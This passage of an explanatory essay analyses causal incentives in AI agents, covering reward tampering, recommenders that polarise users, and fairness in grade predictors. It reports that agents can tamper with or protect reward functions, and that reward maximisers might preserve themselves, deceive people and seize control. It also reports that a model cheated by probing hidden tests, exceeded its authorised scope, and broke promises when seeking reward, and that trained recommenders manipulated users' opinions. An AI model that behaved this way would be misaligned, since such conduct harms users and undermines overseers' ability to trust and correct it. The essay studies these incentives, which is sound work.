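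If nothing else threatens the function, protecting it means leaving it alone. But if the user is back on the grid and passing the user installs the ordinary function, then passing the user leads to a reward of 1 and walking around the user leads to a reward of 2, so the optimal agent walks around. That breaks one of the paper's two conditions, and elsewhere the paper classifies preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering. The exception therefore needs a further condition, that nobody is going to correct the function. This is a lot to assume, because designers would presumably want to correct a function that gives the maximum reward for everything.

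*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the same kind of protective incentive in a different agent. That agent would have an incentive to block physical processes that could otherwise corrupt its reward function. But here too, the incentive depends on the reward values. In a simulation, the agent avoids only changes to its reward function that would make a material difference. It receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds. If a change raised the reward for electric cars but kept it below 2, the agent would still build petrol cars, so the change would not affect its decision.

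An agent can also have a reason to change its reward function and then a reason to protect the new one. Once it has installed a function that always gives the maximum reward, it is in the situation the footnote describes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this second stage is the dangerous one. To keep getting that reward, the agent would need to keep its computer powered and repaired and stop people from interfering, which gives it reasons to preserve itself, deceive them and gain control over its surroundings. The argument assumes that the agent actually maximises reward over a very long future. It doesn't apply to an agent whose task ends after one delivery, because that agent has no later reward to protect.

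The formal definition can't separate these two kinds of reason. The sign of the difference doesn't distinguish them, because the agent would do worse in both cases. The original tamperer would drop from 2 to 0 if the rock setting were as honest work leaves it, and the agent with the maximal function would drop from 2 to 1. The definition starts its comparison from the outcome of the optimal policy and makes no reference to the state before the agent acted.

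The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) can help because it picks out particular outcomes, not just variables. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it, perhaps along with others, would make some alternative policy at least as good as the one the agent chose. Every outcome in the guaranteed set must be needed for this to hold.

The original tamperer's alternative is honest work. If the rock setting were guaranteed to be +1, honest work would still yield a reward of only 1, because it delivers no rock. If the rock's delivery were guaranteed too, honest work would yield 2. The tamperer therefore intends both the +1 setting and the delivery of the rock. Its intended setting differs from the starting one, so it intends a change. For the agent that walks around the user, it is enough to guarantee that the maximal function stays in place, because passing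 the user would then not reduce its reward. This agent intends the function to keep its starting value, so it intends to prevent a change.

When the reward is capped and deliveries are reliable, then without any guarantee, honest work is already as good as tampering. So by the same test, even an agent that happens to tamper doesn't intend to flip the setting.

### From specified models to trained ones

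The analysis above concerns optimal policies in models whose numbers are known. For trained systems, the evidence comes from observing their behavior. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some cases, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

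METR's "cheating" category is broader than reward tampering because it includes exploiting any bug in the evaluation environment and using any strategy the task forbids. In both examples the model learned about the scoring instead of altering it, which is closer to gaining an extra observation than to flipping a setting. Such behaviour also varies between models. OpenAI later tested whether models exceed their authorised scope when they face a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

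Suppose someone had fully specified one of METR's tasks and proved that there was no control incentive on its scoring. Some policy could then reach the best attainable score without depending on any change to the scoring, so training on that task would give tampering no advantage over that policy.

A proof that the incentive is absent wouldn't show that the trained model leaves the scoring alone. Tampering might tie for best, as it does under the cap. The model might have learned to tamper on other tasks, where that raised its reward, and still do it here. Or the specification might have left out something like the 10 percent of deliveries that fail, which is easy to overlook and enough to reverse the result. Even if the incentive is proven to be present, the trained model may not tamper. It may be far from optimal and may never have found a way to tamper. And if the incentive is only to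 protect the scoring, there may be nothing for the model to change.

A proof about rewards also doesn't settle whether a model is aiming at reward. A model can consistently take actions that lead to high reward without having any internal representation of reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested for reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then comparing how the copies behaved. This resembles the test for whether a policy responds to a variable, but it applies to the one policy the model has learned rather than to every optimal policy. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke an explicit promise 87 percent of the time when the documents implied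 that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

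## A recommender and its users' opinions

The tampering agent raised its reward by changing how its work was scored. A recommender system that earns reward from clicks may have no access to its scoring, but it can change the people who click. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) treats this as a separate problem. The rule that turns clicks into reward stays as the designers wrote it, and only the user's response to later posts changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that most redesigns meant to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function don't carry over.

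Everitt and colleagues use a recommender as a running example. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests, and they don't want the system to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. In the diagram, the recommender sees a model of the user's original opinions and chooses posts. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions affect clicks. The path

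posts → later opinions → clicks

runs from the decision through opinions to utility, so the control rule flags the later opinions. It doesn't flag the original opinions, which the posts come too late to change.

### Putting numbers on the diagram

A small model with illustrative numbers can show when the flagged incentive is real. The recommender fills a user's feed with either political or apolitical posts and earns 1 if the user clicks, 0 otherwise. Every user starts out calm, so the recommender has nothing to learn about original opinions. The other assumptions are:

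- Political posts polarise a calm user with probability 0.6, and apolitical posts never do.
- Users click apolitical posts with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions.
- Calm users click political posts with probability 0.4, and polarised users click them with probability v.

A single random draw settles each click, so a user who would click at a probability of 0.4 would also click at 0.5.

Political posts leave 40 percent of users calm and polarise the rest, so on average they earn

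0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × v = 0.16 + 0.6v.

Suppose v is 0.8. Political posts then earn 0.64 and apolitical posts earn 0.5, so the only optimal policy is to show political posts. To check for a control incentive, we keep the political posts but give users the opinions they would have had with an apolitical feed. Everyone is then calm and clicks with probability 0.4. Since 0.4 differs from 0.64, the incentive is present. It also explains why the policy shows political posts, because they would earn less than apolitical ones if they didn't change opinions.

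With v lowered to 0.5, political posts earn only 0.46, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. If its users had the opinions that a political feed would have given them, 60 percent would be polarised, but they would still click apolitical posts with probability 0.5. Utility wouldn't change, so there is no control incentive on opinions.

The switch happens where the two kinds of post earn the same:

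0.16 + 0.6v = 0.5, so v = 0.34 / 0.6 ≈ 0.567.

Both policies are optimal at exactly that value. Users' opinions make no difference under the apolitical policy, so the tie rules out the incentive. The incentive is present only above that value, although the diagram is the same throughout.

Clicks are independent of opinions only when the feed is apolitical, and, as in the combination lock example, the decision determines whether that context arises. An analyst who deleted the arrow from opinions to clicks would therefore miss a real incentive at v = 0.8.

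### An incentive with no effect on behaviour

The absence at v = 0.5 is fragile. Suppose that polarised users are very slightly keener on everything and click apolitical posts with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Political posts still earn 0.46, so the recommender still shows apolitical ones, its users all stay calm, and it earns 0.5. But if those users had the opinions that a political feed would have produced, it would earn

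0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.506.

That differs from 0.5, so the formal control incentive is back, although the recommender behaves exactly as before and polarises nobody. It would gain slightly if users became polarised without being shown political posts, but it has no way to make that happen.

We can reuse the guarantee test for intent from the tampering example to find out whether opinions are a reason for the recommender's choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* developed that test from a definition Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018.

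The apolitical feed keeps users calm. If we guarantee that they stay calm, political posts still earn only 0.4, less than the apolitical feed's 0.5. If we guarantee the clicks instead, political posts become as good as apolitical ones. The recommender therefore intends the clicks but doesn't intend to keep users calm. It doesn't intend to polarise them either, since nobody is polarised under its policy.

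The single random draw matters because the definition also allows a guarantee that holds only for some settings of the noise. Suppose separate draws determined what a user would do when calm and when polarised. Then 12 percent of users (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5) would be polarised by a political post and not click it, but would have clicked it had they stayed calm. Guaranteeing calm for only those users would raise the click rate for political posts from 0.46 to 0.58, so under the definition the recommender would intend to keep them calm. Carey uses a simpler version in which a guarantee covers every setting, so the number of draws makes no difference.

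### Two tests for intent

The test gives an odd result at v = 0.8, where the recommender polarises 60 percent of its users and political posts are worth showing only if it does so. If we guarantee the same polarisation under an apolitical feed, that feed still earns only 0.5, well short of 0.64, because users' opinions don't affect whether they click apolitical posts. Under the definition, the recommender therefore intends to get clicks but does not intend to influence opinions.

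Carey's thesis has a second test that handles this case better. He calls the existing definition *additive* intent, because it gives the alternative policy an effect that it would otherwise lack. His *subtractive* intent takes an effect away from the chosen policy. For a chosen policy that is strictly better than the alternative, and leaving aside the requirement that every variable in the set be needed, the two conditions are:

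- Additive: the alternative, with opinions as they are under the chosen policy, earns at least as much as the chosen policy.
- Subtractive: the chosen policy, with opinions as they would be under the alternative, earns no more than the alternative.

At v = 0.8, political posts with calm users earn 0.4, less than the 0.5 for apolitical posts, so there is subtractive intent to influence opinions. In the 0.51 case, the apolitical feed with partly polarised users earns 0.506, more than the 0.46 for political posts, so subtractive intent is also absent. The test for subtractive intent is stricter than the similar test for a control incentive. Any change in utility is enough for a control incentive, but subtractive intent requires a loss large enough to eliminate the policy's advantage.

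The result of the additive test also depends on what else the recommender could do. Suppose it could show mildly worded political posts that polarise nobody but, apart from that difference, get clicked as often as ordinary political posts. These would earn 0.4, so at v = 0.8 the recommender would still choose the ordinary ones. But if we guaranteed the polarisation, the mild posts would earn 0.64 as well, and the recommender would now count as intending to polarise under the additive test, even though its behaviour and its effect on users are the same as before. Anyone who reports that a system lacks the intent to manipulate should therefore say which test they used and which alternatives they compared.

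Another difference is that both tests use a model of what the agent believes, while a control incentive concerns the environment as it is.

### Polarisation as a side effect

A recommender can also change opinions without gaining anything from the change. Suppose users click political posts with probability 0.7 and apolitical ones with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions. The recommender shows political posts, and 60 percent of its users end up polarised. Its click rate is 0.7 and would be the same with calm users, so it has no control incentive on opinions, and both tests for intent come out negative.

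In this case the arrow from opinions to clicks is unused, and removing it from the diagram would remove the control flag without helping the users. Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the path through later opinions by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. That wouldn't help the users either, because the predictions would be 0.7 and 0.5 and the recommender would make the same choice.

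Carey's *impact incentive* covers such side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the variable's expected distance from its value under a baseline policy exceeds a given threshold. Suppose the baseline is the apolitical feed, and the distance is 1 if a user's opinions differ under the two policies and 0 if they don't. The expected distance is then 0.6, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.6. The graphical rule is looser than the control rule. It flags any variable downstream of the decision if some utility node is also downstream of the decision, even if the variable isn't on the path from the decision to that node.

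The table shows the four cases. The fourth column shows what the recommender would earn if it kept its best choice but users had the opinions the other feed would give them.

| Case | Apolitical posts earn | Political posts earn | Best choice with the other feed's opinions | Control incentive on opinions | Intent to influence opinions | Impact incentive (apolitical baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
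| Polarised users click political posts at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.4 | Present | Subtractive only | Present |
| Polarised users click political posts at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| As above, but polarised users click apolitical posts at 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.506 | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Clicks ignore opinions (0.7 political, 0.5 apolitical) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Absent | Absent | Present |

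In these four cases, the control incentive does not predict whether users end up polarised. It is present in one of the two cases where they do and in one of the two where they don't. The impact incentive matches the outcome in all four cases, but only because the baseline is a feed that leaves everyone calm. With a political feed as the baseline, all four verdicts in the last column would flip.

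A designer might respond to the side effect by penalising the recommender for each user it polarises. With a penalty of 0.5, political posts in the last case earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the recommender switches to apolitical ones. (Any penalty above one third is enough.) This removes the impact but creates a control incentive on opinions, because the recommender would earn only 0.2 if its users had the opinions that a political feed produces. Carey points out that such penalties generally have this effect, since they give an agent a reason to keep the variable near its baseline. A designer who treated every control incentive as a defect would therefore reject the safer recommender.

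### Longer horizons

The model so far has one round, but a real recommender serves the same user many times. Suppose that v is 0.55, slightly below the single-round switching point of 0.567. In one round, political posts earn 0.49, which is less than apolitical posts earn. Over two rounds, political posts polarise 84 percent of users by the end and earn 0.526 in the second round, so their total is 1.016, compared with 1 for apolitical posts. The switching point drops to about 0.539. With more rounds it keeps falling towards 0.5, because the early loss from showing political posts to calm users matters less and less.

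*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It considers a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and one action moves them irreversibly from the first to the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the feed, where polarisation is random, but the comparison is the same, between v and 0.5. The condition depends on the size of the rewards, which a causal diagram doesn't show.

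In one example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first, so the assistant loses 100 points, but he then becomes a believer and it gains 100 for each further exposure. The influence yields a net gain from the third step on.

In another of their examples, though, clickbait earns more at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that looks one step ahead always shows it and one that plans further ahead doesn't, so shortening the horizon isn't a reliable fix.

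"Incentive" has a different meaning in their paper. An incentive is present if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop compared with doing nothing, whether or not the agent gains from the change. This is closer to Carey's impact incentive than to a control incentive. For example, the short-sighted clickbait recommender loses its users' trust, but this is a side effect because the loss comes too late to affect the reward it is maximising.

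A longer horizon also gives the idle incentive in the 0.51 case something to do. Over eight rounds, an apolitical feed earns 4. Opening with one political round and showing apolitical posts for the other seven earns

0.46 + 7 × 0.506 = 4.002.

The gain is tiny, but the recommender now does best by polarising users with posts they like less and then exploiting their new opinions. Intent was absent in the one-round model only because the recommender had no later rounds in which to benefit. An incentive that changes nothing in a short model may therefore be worth rechecking if the system will run for longer.

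### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans found this strategy in a recommender that had to learn from experience. After reading the control incentive off a diagram, they simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns a reward of 1 per click. The simulation had five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts by clicking left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Drawing on research into social media, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

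The recommender learned through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It followed the same patterns with politically committed users who weren't part of its training.

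Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's click probability for left-wing posts by 1.1 (an illustrative figure). Showing one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1, but adds 0.04 expected clicks to every left-wing recommendation after it. The recommender gains clicks overall only if at least eight such recommendations follow, so it polarises the user early in the session and then shows left-wing posts.

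The exception was the centrist user, who mostly received centrist posts, in line with their initial preferences. The reward and the diagram were the same as for the other users, but the simulation's rule for polarisation applied only to left-wing and right-wing users. Although the diagram had an arrow from posts to opinions, posts did not change the centrist's opinions, so the recommender had nothing to gain from trying to tamper with them.

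It is less clear how much the recommender gained from tampering with the other users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the most clicks per recommendation. The simple policy earned similar rewards, which they take as a further reason for concern, since training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though others did about as well. But on average a third of the simple policy's ten random recommendations come from the opposing source, so it also polarises users to some extent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a recommender would do if it never polarised anyone.

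Carey's thesis also points out that the incentives flagged in a diagram of a Q-learner depend on how one draws the learner. If one draws it as an agent that maximises reward over time, the control rule flags the future state of its environment. One can instead draw it as a function that picks whichever action has the highest estimated value. The rule then no longer flags the future state, and the effect on that state counts as a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, so any harm it does is the same.

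In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran a different simulation, which represented a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users started at around 130 degrees and gradually shifted towards preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. The simulation also made users' choices less random when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and even less random near 270 degrees. Less random choices yield more engagement, so a recommender could gain by moving users' preferences to 270 degrees.

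A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement shifted its users' preferences. It averaged 7.49 points of engagement per user, against 5.71 for a myopic recommender trained only on the immediate response. Judged by users' initial preferences, however, the same recommendations scored −0.08 for the long-term recommender and 1.99 for the myopic one. The myopic recommender also moved users in the same direction, though much less. Its reward is measured before their preferences change, so no path runs from its choice through later preferences to that reward. The shift it caused was a side effect, like the polarisation in the feed where clicks don't depend on opinions.

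They then trained a long-term recommender whose reward also counted how well its choices suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. It scored 6.21 when measured by initial preferences. Its engagement fell by about 30 percent to 5.28, below the myopic recommender's, though the paper calls the loss slight.

These results depend heavily on the user model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting will have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise built in the polarisation that their recommender exploited. Both simulations show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use such an incentive when it exists. How often it exists with real users depends on quantities like v, which neither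 simulation measured.

The 2022 simulation uses a random feed as a baseline for how people's preferences would develop without a recommender. Like the apolitical feed in the table, this baseline is open to dispute. Users with a random feed drifted towards 80 degrees, so preferences changed considerably even on this "natural" course. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that such a baseline ignores what users want their preferences to be. Someone who hopes to develop a taste for classical music may welcome a recommender that helps them do so, but a penalty for departing from the random feed would count against that recommender.

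## Sensitive attributes and decision thresholds

When a system judges people, the worry is often what its decisions depend on, rather than what it might change, as with the recommender. This is a question of response incentives. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want to treat students differently because of their race or gender.

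In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their university grade:

race → high school → education → grade.

The predictor receives the student's school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of the predicted grade. Gender has no effect on grades in this imagined group of students, so the rule for response incentives drops gender as an observation that can't help and keeps the school. This leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the rule flags race, although race is not one of the predictor's inputs.

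### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

P(D_{a′} = d | c, a) = P(D = d | c, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every context c that can occur together with a. D_{a′} is the decision that the policy would have made if A had been a′. To calculate the left side, we use the person's actual attribute and context to update the probabilities of the noise terms. Then we change the attribute to a′ and work out the decision again.

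Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when there is a response incentive on A. The connection is easiest to see for a policy that doesn't randomise. The context determines its decision, so the policy is fair only if changing the attribute leaves that decision the same.

An attribute can make a decision unfair only if it lies upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. But in every model with this diagram, some optimal policy ignores gender, so a predictor never has to be unfair with respect to gender to be as accurate as possible.

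Everitt and colleagues write that the incentive is present for race, but the diagram shows only that it is possible. They do the same for users' opinions in the recommender example.

### When the school doesn't change the prediction

Suppose grades are pass or fail and there are two racial groups of equal size. The numbers for the grade predictor are illustrative. Students in group 1 attend the better school with probability 0.8, and students in group 2 with probability 0.3. The pass rate is 0.9 for students from the better school and 0.6 for students from the other one. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

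Students from either school are more likely to pass than fail, so the best policy is to predict "pass" for everyone. Overall, 55 percent of students come from the better school, so this policy is right with probability

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.765.

The only optimal policy makes the same prediction for everyone, and knowing a student's school can't improve on it. The school is therefore immaterial, and there is no response incentive on race. Race still affects grades, and the school still carries information about them, but never enough to change the prediction.

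Now lower the other school's pass rate from 0.6 to 0.4. Predicting "pass" for everyone is right with probability 0.675. Predicting "fail" for students from the other school raises this to

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.765,

where 0.6 is now the other school's failure rate. The school is material, and the only optimal policy is to predict "pass" for students from the better school and "fail" for the rest.

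That policy is counterfactually unfair. Suppose a single random draw between 0 and 1 determines which school a student attends. Students in group 1 attend the better school if the draw is below 0.8, and students in group 2 if it is below 0.3. Half of all students have a draw between these two values and would have attended the other school had their race been different. A group 1 student at the better school must have a draw below 0.8, so the probability that it is also below 0.3 is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The predictor always gives this student a "pass", but would have done so with probability only 0.375 had the student belonged to group 2.

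Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the school from the predictor, which removes the response incentive in every model with this diagram. In the first model, this doesn't reduce accuracy, because knowing the school doesn't improve the predictions. In the second, it reduces accuracy by 9 percentage points.

Not everyone would call the second predictor unfair. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that critics of counterfactual fairness object that an attribute may affect a decision through a variable that is a reasonable basis for the decision, as a school arguably is. They describe a narrower test, which counts an incentive as unfair only if the predictor would also benefit from learning the attribute. Race adds no information here once the school is known, so the second predictor passes this test even though its prediction for half the students depends on their race.

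### The threshold

The second model differs from the first in that 0.5 now lies between the schools' pass rates. The cut-off is 0.5 only because both kinds of error carry the same penalty. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem, in which the penalties differ.

Let p be a student's probability of passing, c_P the cost of a wrong "pass" and c_F the cost of a wrong "fail". Predicting "pass" has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_P, and predicting "fail" has an expected cost of p·c_F. So "pass" is the better prediction when

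(1 − p)c_P < p·c_F,

which rearranges to

p > t, where t = c_P / (c_P + c_F).

The school affects the best prediction only if t lies strictly between the two pass rates. Since race affects which school students attend, this is also the condition for a response incentive on race.

With the original pass rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the incentive is therefore present if t is between 0.6 and 0.9, meaning that a wrong "pass" is between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a wrong "fail". If it is three times as bad, t is 0.75, and the best policy is to predict "pass" only for students from the better school. If it is more than nine times as bad, the best policy is to predict "fail" for everyone, and the incentive is absent again. The university can thus create or remove the incentive by changing how bad it considers each error, even if the students and schools stay the same.

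We can also calculate what the school is worth to the predictor. Let w be the share of students from the better school, and let r₁ and r₀ be the higher and lower pass rates. When t lies between them, seeing the school reduces the expected cost by

(c_P + c_F) × the smaller of (1 − w)(t − r₀) and w(r₁ − t).

The first term is the saving compared with predicting "pass" for everyone, and the second is the saving compared with predicting "fail" for everyone. In the model with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.4 and equal costs of 1, the formula gives 2 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.09, as before. As t approaches either pass rate, this value shrinks to zero, but until it reaches zero, half of the students would still get a different prediction if their race were different.

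If the other school's pass rate is exactly 0.5, "pass" and "fail" are equally good predictions for its students. Predicting "pass" for everyone is optimal and fair, so there is no response incentive on race. But predicting "pass" only for students from the better school is just as accurate, and it is unfair. Another optimal policy predicts "pass" for the other school's women and "fail" for its men, although the diagram rules out a response incentive on gender. The absence of an incentive guarantees that some optimal policy is fair, but training might still produce an unfair one.

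### Scoring forecasts instead of decisions

Suppose the university asks the model for the probability that each student will pass and penalises the squared difference between this forecast and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the true pass rate. With the original pass rates, the best forecasts are 0.9 for students from the better school and 0.6 for the others. If the model can't see which school a student attended, the best forecast is 0.765 for everyone.

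The average penalty is 0.1575 with the school and about 0.1798 without it, so the school is worth about 0.022. In general, it is worth

w(1 − w)(r₁ − r₀)²,

which is positive whenever the pass rates differ. The best forecasts are unique, and they respond to race. The diagram, the students and the pass rates are the same as in the first model, but the new scoring rule has brought the incentive back.

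Hiding the school would remove it again, with a loss of 0.022. Learning a student's race would then be worth about 0.006, because the groups' overall pass rates are 0.84 and 0.69. Everitt and colleagues warn about this situation because any other input that correlated with race would then be useful to the predictor.

### Race as a cause of harmless differences

Squared error doesn't always restore the incentive. Suppose there are three schools, North, South and West. Students from North and South pass with probability 0.9, and students from West with probability 0.4. In group 1, 60 percent attend North and 20 percent attend South. In group 2, 20 percent attend North and 60 percent attend South. The remaining 20 percent of each group attend West, and race has no effect on which students these are.

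Seeing the school now raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, so the school is material. But race only moves students between North and South, which have the same pass rate. A student's race therefore changes neither the best forecast nor the best pass/fail prediction, and there is no response incentive on race under either scoring rule. Each arrow on the path from race to grade still represents a real effect, since race affects the school and the school affects the grade. The incentive is absent for the same reason as in the greenhouse example, where the heater moved the temperature only within a range that made no difference to the crop.

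This conclusion depends on an assumption that can't be tested with data about race, schools and grades. Suppose each group still sends 20 percent of its students to West, but race determines which students go. Everyone from group 1 at West would have attended North or South as a member of group 2, and everyone from group 2 at West would have attended North or South as a member of group 1. The shares are unchanged, so any data set would look the same. Yet 40 percent of students would get a different prediction if their race were different, and the response incentive is present. Equal rates across groups therefore don't establish counterfactual fairness, which depends on what would have happened to each individual.

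### Gaps that the scoring rule introduces

The same method works for other definitions of fairness. As Carey notes, one can take any definition and ask whether every optimal policy violates it. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, do this for gaps between groups. They compare the gap in average predictions with the gap in actual outcomes and call the difference *introduced total variation*:

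size of the gap in predictions − size of the gap in outcomes.

If the measure is positive, the predictor has widened the gap already in the data. The table shows this measure for the two-school grade predictor.

| Pass rates and scoring | Best prediction | Response incentive on race | Gap in outcomes | Gap in predictions | Introduced total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, equal error costs | "Pass" for everyone | Absent | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
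| 0.9 and 0.4, equal error costs | "Pass" for the better school only | Present | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.6, wrong "pass" costs three times as much | "Pass" for the better school only | Present | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.6, squared error | Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 | Present | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Squared error creates a response incentive but doesn't widen the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on the example's particular numbers. If any loss function (the rule that penalises errors) is allowed, a diagram admits an incentive to widen the gap exactly when some potentially useful input could be statistically related to the sensitive attribute. The school is such an input, so this diagram admits the incentive.

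Squared error is one of the loss functions for which the expected outcome is an optimal prediction. For these loss functions, two further conditions are necessary. The sensitive attribute must not be an input, and it must be able to carry information about the outcome beyond what the inputs provide. The second condition fails in the grade predictor, because race provides no further information once the school is known.

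The proof takes two steps. Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the prediction and F the inputs. Then

E[Ŷ | a] = E[E[Y | F] | a] = E[E[Y | F, a] | a] = E[Y | a].

The middle step is valid because the attribute a is either already in F or adds no information to it. Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average outcome.

A scoring rule can thus look good by one standard and bad by the other. Rewarding correct pass/fail predictions removes both the response incentive and the gap in predictions when the two schools' pass rates are 0.9 and 0.6, but it doubles the gap when they are 0.9 and 0.4. Squared error never widens the gap in this diagram, but it makes the forecast depend on race whenever the pass rates differ.

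A small difference in outcomes can become a large one in predictions. In an example from Ashurst and colleagues, 80 percent of men applying for a job have maths degrees and 20 percent have statistics degrees, while for women the figures are reversed. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent. The gap between men and women is 0.012 in both the test results and the best squared-error forecasts, but 0.6 in the best pass/fail predictions.

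*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) splits a gap in decisions into a part that comes from the score and a part that comes from turning the score into a decision. It defines the *margin complement* as the thresholded decision (1 or 0) minus the score, so the gap in decisions is the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements. For the predictor with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.4, this gives 0.50 = 0.25 + 0.25, so the threshold contributes half the gap. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal error costs, it gives 0 = 0.15 − 0.15, so the threshold cancels the gap in scores.

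They argue that regulators should decide whether to allow the threshold's contribution to differences between groups. A rule might let a company use a score that reflects a real difference in outcomes but forbid it from widening that difference by applying a threshold. In COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants in Florida, they found that thresholding strongly affected racial differences along every type of causal pathway they examined.

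### When adding the attribute helps

Everitt and colleagues fix the grade predictor by hiding an input. Ashurst and colleagues prove that with a well-behaved loss function, adding the sensitive attribute as an input always removes the incentive to widen the gap. Their example is a music course in which men and women are equally talented and do equally well in the final test. The predictor's only input is the result of an initial test. All talented men pass that test, but only 90 percent of talented women do. Untalented students of either sex pass it 5 percent of the time.

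The outcomes have no gender gap, but the best pass/fail predictions have a gap of 0.05 and the best squared-error forecasts a gap of 0.04. Failing the initial test is weaker evidence against a woman than against a man, but a predictor without gender as an input must give both the same forecast. Adding gender as an input raises the forecast for women who failed from about 0.10 to 0.14, and the gap disappears. (For men who failed, the paper's table gives a forecast of 0.01, but its assumptions imply 0.05.) The forecast for women who passed falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, which they may well consider unfair. The predictor now uses gender directly, so closing the group gap doesn't make it counterfactually fair.

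A model can narrow the gap between groups and still introduce a different problem. In another of their examples, human reviewers score CVs. They value maths and statistics degrees equally at 5 points, but add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. A model trained on these scores, with only the degree as input, gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because 80 percent of mathematicians are men and 80 percent of statisticians are women. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model penalises a degree for being popular with women, which the reviewers did not do.

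Ashurst and colleagues tested how often incentives to widen the gap occur by generating random six-variable models whose diagrams met their conditions. Of 1,000 models scored on correct predictions, 20 percent had introduced total variation above 0.01. With a well-behaved loss function and its stricter conditions, the figure was 16 percent. At least four in five of the flagged models therefore did not exceed that threshold, though the researchers describe the proportion that did as large. These figures depend on how the researchers drew the random probabilities. They also concern group gaps, so they don't measure how often a flagged response incentive is present.

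These theorems also assume optimal predictors. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training can favour majority groups and produce predictors that neglect minority-specific features, and that overcoming this takes additional training. A trained system could therefore be unfair in a way that no optimal predictor for its task would be.

### Scores behind decisions

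A system that makes yes-or-no decisions often computes a score first. Suppose the grade predictor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two applicants who differ only in race, and predicts "pass" for any score above 0.5. Race then affects the score but not the decision, so an analysis of the score finds a response incentive on race, while an analysis of the decision alone does not. The difference matters if the university also uses the scores to rank applicants or award scholarships.

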